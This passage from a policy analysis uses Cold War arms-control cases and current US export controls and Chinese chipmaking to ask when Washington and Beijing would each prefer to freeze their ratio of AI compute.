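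SALT I set unequal limits of 2,348 Soviet launchers and 1,710 American ones, which gave the Soviets 58% of the total, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. The agreement's protocol, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), set the submarine ceilings. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains that either side could reach its submarine ceiling only by retiring older launchers, so the extra submarine missiles didn't raise the totals.

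| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,348 |
| Heavy bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 190 |

The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office, which appear to be talking points for defending the agreements, give the reasoning of a side that expects to fall further behind. The Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The United States had no new launchers on the way and couldn't compete in numbers before 1978. The notes therefore recommend comparing the agreement with what would happen without one, rather than with an ideal one.

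One critique of that comparison, republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), is that supporters measured the limits against presumed Soviet levels five years later and ignored the levels when the talks began. Kissinger's office had the better test for deciding whether to sign in 1972, because a freeze at the lower Soviet levels of 1969 was no longer available. But the result depended on a forecast by officials who were trying to win support for the agreement, and they conceded in their own notes that the Soviets might not have planned to add to their land-based missiles. The critics' comparison is useful for estimating how much the United States had lost by not getting a freeze earlier.

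It is less obvious why the Soviet Union signed while it was still gaining. It got limits on American missile defences, and the freeze on its launchers lasted only five years. It also kept the right to build more modern submarines and to put several warheads on each missile. When the State Department submitted the agreement to Nixon, it described it as limited in scope and time until the two sides could negotiate a fuller treaty. The growing side gives up less in a short freeze and, judging by Fearon's bargaining model, a short freeze is also less worth fighting over.

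The five-year term suited Washington too. A new submarine would be nearly ready when the agreement came up for review, and Kissinger's office expected this to strengthen the American position. So the United States was trying to freeze the numbers while it was behind and renegotiate them when its own programmes were ready.

The United States was also gaining in warheads. It was fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. According to Kissinger's office, this would roughly double the number of warheads on America's Minuteman missiles, from 1,100 to 2,100, without adding any silos. The freeze stopped the Soviets from adding launchers but let the Americans keep adding warheads. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have pursued arms control for advantage as well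 as for disarmament and stability, often all at once. An agreement that limits only what the other side is building is a good example of arms control pursued for advantage.

Many senators looked only at the number of launchers. Before Congress approved the agreement, Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment urging the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any later treaty. In 1974 the two governments agreed to a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. Like the Japanese navy, the Senate disliked a visibly lower number even when other terms made up for it. If the compute ratio were frozen at 10 to 1, China would be allowed a tenth as much as America, far less than the three-fifths Japan was allowed.

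### Multiple warheads, 1969–72

The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any. The Soviet Union was likely to catch up, so the American share of these weapons could only fall. The timing model therefore suggests that Washington should have tried hard for a ban while it still had a monopoly.

Both governments did propose bans, but on terms the other was unlikely to accept. According to Kissinger's office, the Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, while the Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment. The American version would have left the Soviets without a tested weapon, while the United States kept the knowledge from its own tests. The Soviet version would have stopped the Americans from deploying a weapon that worked, while Soviet engineers kept testing until they had one too. In effect, the two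 sides chose different dates for the freeze, since the American ban would have fixed the technical gap immediately and the Soviet ban would have left time to close it.

Verification explains the American offer of a test ban just as well. Missile tests are visible from a distance, but checking that a factory isn't producing MIRVs requires inspectors, whom the Soviets refused to admit. Kissinger's office gives only this explanation. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the Americans wanted a test ban because it would preserve their lead, because they could verify it, or, as is probable, for both reasons.

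The United States might also have been following the timing model with a short horizon. It was about to deploy hundreds of MIRVed missiles, so its lead in warheads would keep growing for a few years before it shrank. A government that discounts the future heavily, or that thinks its rival is far behind, could reasonably want to benefit from that lead before agreeing to a freeze.

The American lead in MIRVs was brief. The Soviet Union tested them in 1973 and deployed them from the middle of the decade. Its land-based missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads. By the late 1970s American planners worried that these warheads could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. The briefing notes of 1972 had listed among the expected criticisms that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs but the Americans couldn't catch up in missile numbers. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had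 thought harder about a world with MIRVs on both sides.

By then a complete ban was also much harder to check. Satellites could be used to count silos, but not the warheads inside each missile. A ban on tests might have been enough before the Soviets had tested, but afterwards each side would have needed a way to confirm what the other's missiles carried.

### Nuclear tests, 1958

The nuclear-test moratorium is the clearest example of how timing affects who gains from a freeze. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific. An immediate halt would have let the Soviets use their new results while the Americans went without theirs.

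The Americans went ahead with their tests, which ran from April to August. On 22 August, four days after the last one, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to start. The Soviets now had reason to object, and they resumed testing at the end of September, finishing in the first days of November. The Americans ran another series in Nevada in October. Each government had proposed a halt soon after completing its own tests, and both hurried to fit in more as Eisenhower's date approached.

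All three countries then stopped testing for almost three years, with no treaty and no inspectors. They could agree on a date because the competing dates were only months apart and each country could finish most of what it had planned. They rushed to test before the deadline, and set off more nuclear explosions in 1958 than in any earlier year. Announcing a date for a compute freeze would create a similar incentive to buy and install chips beforehand.

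The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, after secretly preparing a large series of tests, and two months later it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. The Americans had made no comparable preparations and could manage only small underground tests at first. Because the moratorium didn't limit preparation, it favoured the side that was readier to resume testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

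*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) compares today's AI race to the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for a new détente based on AI arms control. The moratorium partly supports this argument, since it shows that rivals can stop quickly without much trust. But it also shows that a pause settles little if neither side gives up the ability to restart.

### Cost, politics and verification

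Money, rather than expected changes in relative strength, could explain what governments did in these cases. Hughes and Katō both had reasons to think their countries couldn't or wouldn't pay for a naval race. In 1972 the Nixon administration didn't think Congress would fund its full missile-defence system, so it was partly trading away something it didn't expect to get. But in both cases money also affected forecasts of relative strength, because a government that expects its legislature to refuse funds should expect its relative strength to fall, even if its economy is growing.

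Governments can also want agreements for reasons that have little to do with the balance between them. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. If so, their relations with other countries might explain the timing of an agreement better than launcher numbers do. This explanation seems more plausible for the Cold War treaties as a group than for the details of the Interim Agreement, which closely match what each side was building.

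Verification is the strongest rival explanation. Coe and Vaynman start from the observation that arms races are expensive, so two states should be able to agree on the outcome a race would produce and save the money. Even a state that expects to come out ahead should prefer to get there more cheaply. This is a serious objection to the timing model, because if Washington and Beijing agreed that China's share of compute would rise from 9% to 17%, they could write that increase into a treaty today instead of waiting. A dispute over when to freeze the ratio blocks a deal only if the two sides disagree about the forecast, don't trust each other to keep to a schedule, or will only discuss a ratio fixed at one level.

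Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual obstacle to arms agreements is that inspections reveal too much. A state won't sign unless it can detect cheating, but the inspections it needs may also show it where its rival is weak. Often no level of inspection can detect cheating without compromising the rival's security.

They set this out in a model where one state might secretly arm and the other watches. When there are no inspectors, an agreement is possible only if

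δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

The left side is what the first state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. S is what the two states together save by having an agreement, k is the cost of trying to arm in secret, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period. G is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if its rival punishes it. τ is the probability that an attempt is detected if it hasn't yet succeeded, and δ is the weight on the next period compared with this one.

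Suppose S is 2, G is 10, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The rival then has to detect at least 39% of unsuccessful secret attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 93% if the chance is 20%. So when a state can arm quickly, spying from outside may not detect enough attempts, and the agreement will need inspectors. If inspectors would also help the rival win a war or an arms race, there may be no agreement.

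Battleships were easy to limit because they took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. The same governments also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but couldn't agree on any. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspections, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low their military stocks were. Coe and Vaynman explain the missile freeze the same way. The 1964 proposal required inspections, but by 1972 satellites could count launchers.

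But between 1964 and 1972, the Soviet Union had also gone from well behind the United States in launchers to ahead of it. Both the timing model and the verification model predict failure in 1964 and success in 1972, so we can't tell from these two negotiations whether timing or verification mattered more. The interwar talks on armies are ambiguous too. Coe and Vaynman report that France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed militarily inferior. France expected the ratio between them to move against it and wanted inspections to preserve it.

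These four cases are also unrepresentative, because three of them ended in some kind of limit and most arms races don't. Coe and Vaynman found few agreements in any of the three settings they studied, which account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. If rising states usually block limits by refusing to discuss them, there will often be no proposal, conference or treaty for historians to examine, and the four cases would understate how much timing matters. They could also overstate it, since two governments that never agreed on inspections would have had no reason to argue about timing.

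On balance, the cases support a modest version of the timing argument. Governments paid attention to which side was gaining and tried to set dates and choose units that suited them. But the growing side still signed when the freeze was short, when it got something valuable in return, or when it doubted that its growth would continue. None of the four cases shows that a dispute over the date alone was enough to prevent an agreement.

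### How chips differ from ships and missiles

Delaying an agreement would probably matter more for chips than for battleships. Battleships took years to build and served for about twenty, so signing a year later would have changed the naval ratio only slightly. Most AI chips in use are new, so the compute ratio can change much faster. In the earlier hypothetical example, it falls from 10:1 to 6.7:1 in a year.

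Chips are also harder to count. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they look more like interwar aircraft than battleships, since the same chip can serve ordinary customers or a military programme, and chips are small enough to spread over many sites. Satellite images can show large data centres, but not how many chips are inside or what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents should be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Their agreement is more demanding than a freeze on the ratio because it would also restrict what the chips do, but even a simple count would take inspectors into buildings that hold companies' most valuable models and possibly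 government secrets.

Inspections may not have to reveal everything that full access would. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had a similar problem, because a Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked almost the same. The Americans designed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two missiles apart without showing the details of the permitted one. This approach might suit chipmaking. Coe and Vaynman think it is easier to monitor the production of nuclear material, which happens at a few large plants, than to monitor what a state later does with it. Advanced chips also come from a few factories, although monitoring those factories wouldn't help to find chips already sold.

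Small violations would matter less in a compute freeze than they did in naval limits. One extra battleship of the maximum size would have equaled 11% of Japan's allowance. Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would add about 5% to China's estimated stock of 2 million and lower the ratio from 7.0 to 6.7. A freeze at today's totals could therefore work despite some undetected cheating. There would be less room for cheating if the freeze also required deep cuts, because each hidden chip would then be a larger share of the remaining stock.

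Waiting could make inspection harder, as it did with MIRVs. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments delay an agreement, the more likely chips are to spread and the supply chain is to lose the bottlenecks that make tracking possible. A state that waits for a better ratio could be worse off if neither side can check the other's chip count by the time it is ready to sign.

The United States also has an option that it lacked in 1972. At that time, it could slow Soviet shipyards only by agreement, because they didn't depend on American parts. China's supply of AI compute still depends partly on chips and equipment that Washington can try to withhold, so the United States can change the trend while it decides whether to freeze the ratio.

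## How do US export controls change the date Washington would prefer?

Washington's preferred date for a freeze depends partly on its export controls on China, which it has changed several times since 2022. It has a reason to wait if the controls work, and a reason to sign soon if smugglers get around them or a president relaxes them.

### Limits on chips and limits on chipmaking

A ban on chip sales reduces the number of chips China adds that same year, but the chips it already has keep running. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered China before Washington tightened its rules in 2023.

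Limits on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect. A Chinese factory can use its existing machines for years, so refusing to sell it more mainly reduces the number of chips it makes later. The most important machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. China can't buy the newer kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which makes it practical to mass-produce the most advanced chips. It can still buy some of the older kind, deep ultraviolet (DUV). IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes that most Chinese buyers could still get DUV machines good enough for AI chips from the Dutch company ASML, and recommends banning them all. China would struggle to replace them. ASML sold its first machines of this type in 2003, but TSMC didn't begin producing comparable chips in volume until 2018.

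Limits on high-bandwidth memory also work slowly if the buyer has time to prepare. Huawei stockpiled Korean memory in 2024, before Washington restricted sales that December, so the restriction would reduce Huawei's output only once the stockpile ran down.

IFP concludes that limits on chips help the American lead most in the short term, while limits on chipmaking equipment and memory help it most in the long term. If Washington restricted only chips, its share of compute would probably rise for a while and then fall as Chinese factories expanded. Washington would do best to freeze the ratio when its share peaked. Restricting equipment as well would delay that peak.

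### Changes in policy since 2022

Before 2022, American governments generally tried to stay a generation or two ahead of China in key technologies. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Phillips-Robins and Tan quote Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, saying the United States would now seek to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. This aim doesn't specify a ratio at which the lead would be large enough, so a government that pursues it and expects to succeed has little reason to agree to a freeze.

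The Biden administration lowered the performance limit for exported chips over the next two years. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. In May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

Policy on Nvidia's H20 changed even faster. Washington stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, but said later that year that it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. By October, Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy it.

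On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its default had been to refuse such licences, but it would now consider them case by case. Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold for use in the United States, provided that the sales didn't reduce the supply to American customers. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that this limit could still allow up to two million sales.

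BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026, for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that a 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not specify whether that covered rented computing time. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to serve Chinese customers. BIS now says these arrangements were always illegal.

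According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more compute than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

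If BIS enforces this rule, the rule could affect the ratio as much as any BIS limit on direct sales. In the earlier reconstruction, counting rented chips as Chinese lowered the ratio from 7.0 to 4.7, so ending the rentals would raise it back to 7.0. But if the ratio counted only chips inside each country, ending the rentals wouldn't change it.

Congress may go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act:

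- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access from China.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, and then impose controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML. Suppliers would also need US permission to service restricted machines already in China, which could reduce Chinese output sooner than a ban on new sales would.
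- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of tracking their location or monitoring inventories.

None of the three had become law by then, but Congress has passed the defence act every year for half a century.

### How many H200s reached China

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

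A House committee released records showing that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Tencent got permission for all 150,000 chips it requested, and Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

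Beijing then limited H200 imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* in August that a small number of chips were arriving, but that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which cites Reuters.

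Nvidia's accounts suggest a number much smaller than 600,000. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Business Today puts that at 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the previous quarter's figure at less than 1%, so sales over the two quarters probably totalled no more than $3.5 billion. At $40,000 a chip, the low end of the prices IFP found in 2025, that would be fewer than 90,000 chips. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

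On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

It would be hard to decide whether a baseline should count the chips in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have already been exported, but no one on the mainland is using them. Adding 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's 2.02 million in the earlier reconstruction would cut the ratio from 7.0 to 5.4. Beijing could make that change by issuing import permits, without any new decision in Washington.

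### What different export choices would do to the ratio

In October 2025 IFP estimated how much compute each country would gain in 2026 under nine scenarios. The US was then debating whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at about half the price.

IFP assumed that American companies would produce chips equivalent to 26.1 million H100s in 2026, and that Chinese companies would produce the equivalent of about 630,000. American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that didn't go to China, and buyers in partner countries would get the rest. IFP calculated most scenarios twice, once assuming chipmakers could produce extra chips for China and once assuming every chip sold to China would leave one fewer for everyone else.

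The table shows IFP's ratios for new compute. The last two columns apply those ratios to the starting stocks from the earlier reconstruction, 14.2 million for the United States and 2.02 million for China. The results are rough because IFP and the reconstruction count American compute slightly differently.

| Exports in 2026 | New compute, extra supply | New compute, fixed supply | Stock at year's end, extra supply | Stock at year's end, fixed supply |
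|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 31 | 31 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| None, but China smuggles 4% of US output | 11.7 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| China buys 45% of all US chipmakers' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The stock ratio starts at 7.0, so it rises in the first two rows and falls in the other three. Smuggling only 4% of American output to China lowers the ratio for new compute from 31 to less than 12, because China makes so few chips of its own in these projections. Better enforcement could therefore make the American lead much larger.

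China's imports in 2026 were probably closest to the second row. The January rule's performance limit excluded the B30A, and few H200s arrived. IFP had expected any Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or limited because Chinese companies needed the compute, but Beijing was still restricting H200s in November. The scenarios with large exports may therefore overstate how much China would buy even if Washington allowed the sales.

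IFP may also have underestimated Chinese production. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. If each was as powerful as an Ascend 910C, together they equal about 440,000 H100s. Doubling IFP's figure for Chinese production would reduce the second row's year-end ratio from 9.1 to 7.8, and the American lead would still grow, but by much less.

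### Holding a ratio without a treaty

Some proposals would use export licences to keep the ratio near a target. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants Washington to approve chip exports only while American compute is at least 10 times China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who describe his proposal, prefer a target slightly below the current ratio, "perhaps around 8 or 9 to 1", so that American companies can keep some Chinese customers. They would also limit sales to chips about as good as the best China mass-produces.

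The number of exports that a target allows is simple to calculate. If A is the American stock at the end of the year, B is the Chinese stock without legal imports and R is the target ratio, legal exports can be at most

X = A/R − B.

In the smuggling scenario with extra supply, A is 33.8 million and B is 3.7 million. Moolenaar's target of 10 would allow no exports, a target of 9 would allow about 60,000 H100-equivalents, and a target of 8 would allow about 500,000. Without smuggling, B would be about 2.65 million, and even Moolenaar's target would allow roughly 700,000. The uncertainty about smuggling therefore affects the export allowance more than the choice between 8 and 10 does.

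Moolenaar proposes that US intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to this kind of commercial analysis, and worry that an error would lead Washington to wrongly approve or block a whole year's orders. They recommend deciding in advance whether it would be worse to let China have too many chips or to needlessly cost American companies sales.

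A target like this resembles a frozen ratio, but Washington could adopt it without China's agreement or inspectors in China, and could change it at any time. Like a freeze on the ratio alone, the target would do little to slow AI down, and a larger American stock of chips would allow more exports. The target would also stop working if China's own factories grew fast enough, because once exports reach zero, Washington has no more chips to withhold and the ratio can keep falling.

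The January rule's cap of half the American volume is looser because it applies to sales of a particular chip rather than to total compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that the gap would narrow further if Washington used the same 50% limit for more powerful chips. If the limit applied to every American chip sold, China would gain at least half as much compute each year as the United States, and the ratio of American to Chinese accumulated compute would move towards 2 to 1 or lower.

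### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics think controls weaken the lead they are meant to protect. In the Townhall article, a former congressman compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to keep American technology away from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He argues that chip controls give Huawei the same opportunity, and that lost sales leave American companies less money for research. Huawei's shipments rose in the first half of 2026, from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

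In a statement BIS published in January, Kessler used a similar argument to defend H200 sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei has fewer customers to learn from and less money to invest.

IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers because controls on equipment and memory limit production. Beijing can also create demand for Huawei's chips by keeping American chips out of important sectors, so selling more American chips to China wouldn't necessarily take many orders away from Huawei.

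Events in 2026 give this reply some support. Washington allowed H200 sales and approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but Beijing kept most of them out, so American controls clearly weren't the only thing reserving customers for Huawei. But Beijing might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia if Washington hadn't cut off supplies before. The 2026 sales began after years of controls, so they don't show how Chinese companies would have behaved if there had been no controls.

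The satellite comparison also fits some controls better than others. Other countries could already build satellites, while China can't yet replace ASML's machines. The closer parallel would be foreign equipment makers removing American parts from their products so they could sell freely to China. The Match Act risks encouraging this if allies resent it, although the bill provides for negotiations before Washington imposes anything.

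The worst combination for the United States seems to be strict limits on chips and loose limits on chipmaking equipment, because Chinese chipmakers would have a protected market and could buy the machines to supply it.

### Washington's preferred date in three cases

Extending the scenarios shows how each forecast affects timing. In every case below, the United States starts with 14.2 million H100-equivalents, adds 19.6 million in the first year, and doubles its additions each year after that. The growth rates are invented for illustration.

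If controls tighten and hold, China adds 1.7 million in the first year, including smuggled chips, and its additions also double each year. If controls loosen, it adds 4.9 million in the first year, for example by buying 26% of Nvidia's planned output, and its additions double each year after that. If controls tighten but speed up substitution, China again adds 1.7 million in the first year, but its additions triple each year.

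| End of year | Controls tighten and hold | Controls loosen | Controls tighten, substitution speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Washington's best date | As late as possible | Now | After about a year |

When controls hold, Washington gains by waiting, but the gain shrinks each year. Waiting from year 3 to year 4 would raise the American share only from 91.6% to 91.8%. By then, even modest worry about an uncontrolled race could outweigh the benefit of delay.

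When controls loosen, Washington should want to sign immediately, before its own exports shrink its lead. This is slightly odd, because the United States could protect its lead by not selling the chips. Hurrying makes more sense if the people who want a freeze don't decide export policy. For example, a president who supports controls might want a treaty before a successor relaxes them.

When controls speed up substitution, Washington should wait, but only briefly. After one year the ratio would be 9.1, the same as in the forecast where controls hold. A government that took the higher ratio as proof that its policy was working could miss the best moment to sign. By year 4 the ratio would be 4.4, almost as low as if Washington had loosened controls at the start. To tell in time whether controls are holding or speeding up substitution, American officials would need to track how many chips China's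 factories can make, as well as how many China has.

### Why the forecast is unreliable

Washington's forecast of its own share depends on its future export policy, which is hard to predict. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied against a bill that would have given American customers first call on AI chips. A year later, congressional leaders approved the much tougher AI Overwatch Act for the defence bill. The change followed the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Forecasters would have found it difficult to include that victory in a compute forecast.

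Officials within the administration also disagree about export controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But when his bureau announced the restrictions on remote access that November, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS, 2026).

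Suppose Washington is choosing between a freeze today and a freeze in a year, and doesn't know whether controls will hold or loosen. The American share is 87.5% today. By the table's figures, it would be 90.1% after a year if controls held and 83.0% if they loosened. Waiting is worthwhile only if Washington thinks the controls have at least a 64% chance of holding. With even odds, it should sign now, even though waiting would have an even chance of raising its share.

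Putting the controls into law would make the forecast somewhat more reliable, because a president couldn't reverse them alone. This would strengthen the case for waiting if the controls worked. But the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales is guaranteed for only 18 months, and any chips China bought after the ban ended would stay in its stock for years.

### Controls as a substitute for a freeze, or as something to trade for one

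As long as controls keep the ratio steady or rising, Washington can get much of the benefit of a frozen ratio without accepting limits on itself. That makes a treaty less attractive. A treaty would have to provide something controls can't, such as a limit on total compute or the right to inspect Chinese data centres.

China wants to be free of the controls, so Washington can also offer to ease them. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, on the two leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Beijing also has leverage, because it can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

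Washington would win the most concessions by offering to ease its export controls while China still depended on American technology. If China were replacing that technology at an increasing pace, the offer would lose value as the American lead shrank, which would give Washington another reason to sign early. Writing the controls into law would give Beijing more reason to believe that they would last, but the president would then need Congress's help to trade them away.

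Washington would also find it harder to take back a concession on lithography machines than one on chips. If a freeze collapsed, Washington could stop chip sales the next day, leaving China with the chips it had already bought. But China could use any lithography machines it had bought to make new chips for years afterward.

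## How does China's own chipmaking change the date Beijing would prefer?

Washington can bargain with its export controls only while China needs the technology they block, and China is working hard to make that technology itself. Beijing would benefit from delaying a freeze if Chinese factories could soon expand China's compute stock at a faster rate than American companies expand theirs, but so far they can't. China's output is growing quickly, but American additions seem to be growing faster, so China's share of compute will probably fall for several years. Beijing's best date depends on how far that share falls and whether it recovers.

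### What limits output at each step

To make an AI chip, a factory prints copies of the processor, called dies, onto a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The scarcest input sets the number of finished chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies, and Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by a consultancy, counts eight memory stacks on each chip, so

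finished chips = min(dies / 2, memory stacks / 8, packaging capacity).

With two million good dies and four million stacks, Huawei could finish only 500,000 chips, and printing more dies wouldn't help.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints most of the dies. It is the only Chinese company that can mass-produce 7-nanometre processors, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026). Because SMIC can't buy EUV machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes on DUV machines. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that this severely reduces the yield (the share of chips that work) and raises the cost of each chip (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He considers advanced factory capacity China's main bottleneck in the near term, and Liang and Li take a similar view in *China's AI chip race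 leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026).

SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about wafers. According to The Decoder, it forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 by 2027, and that SMIC would stop being the main bottleneck. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure includes the many lines that make simpler chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed most of the surge in demand to AI-related chips other than processors. So the 93.7% figure is weak evidence of a shortage on the advanced lines.

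SMIC may also become less dependent on ASML. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has started making its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its most advanced chips, and is moving them towards limited commercial use. If they work reliably, SMIC could keep expanding even if the Netherlands cut off ASML's sales to it, though it would still need several passes to print its most advanced chips.

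Memory looks like the tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, by the end of 2026. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* puts its yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. At 25%, CXMT gets about a third as many usable chips as SK Hynix from the same production run. But raising the yield to 50% would double CXMT's output without a new factory, so supply could grow quickly once engineers solve the main problems.

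Analysts disagree about how soon that will be. Futurum puts China one product generation behind. People familiar with CXMT told The Information that it trails the leaders by three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion) from a stock listing in July 2026 and plans to expand capacity in 2027, but one of The Standard's sources thought its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

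JP Morgan estimates, according to 3DTested, that SMIC takes about six months to turn a wafer into finished dies, and that packaging and assembly take two more. New factory capacity that opened in January would therefore add no chips before September. This delay also makes it harder to set a baseline for a freeze, because eight months' worth of partly made chips would be in the factories on any date the two governments chose.

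### Huawei's roadmap and the EUV machine

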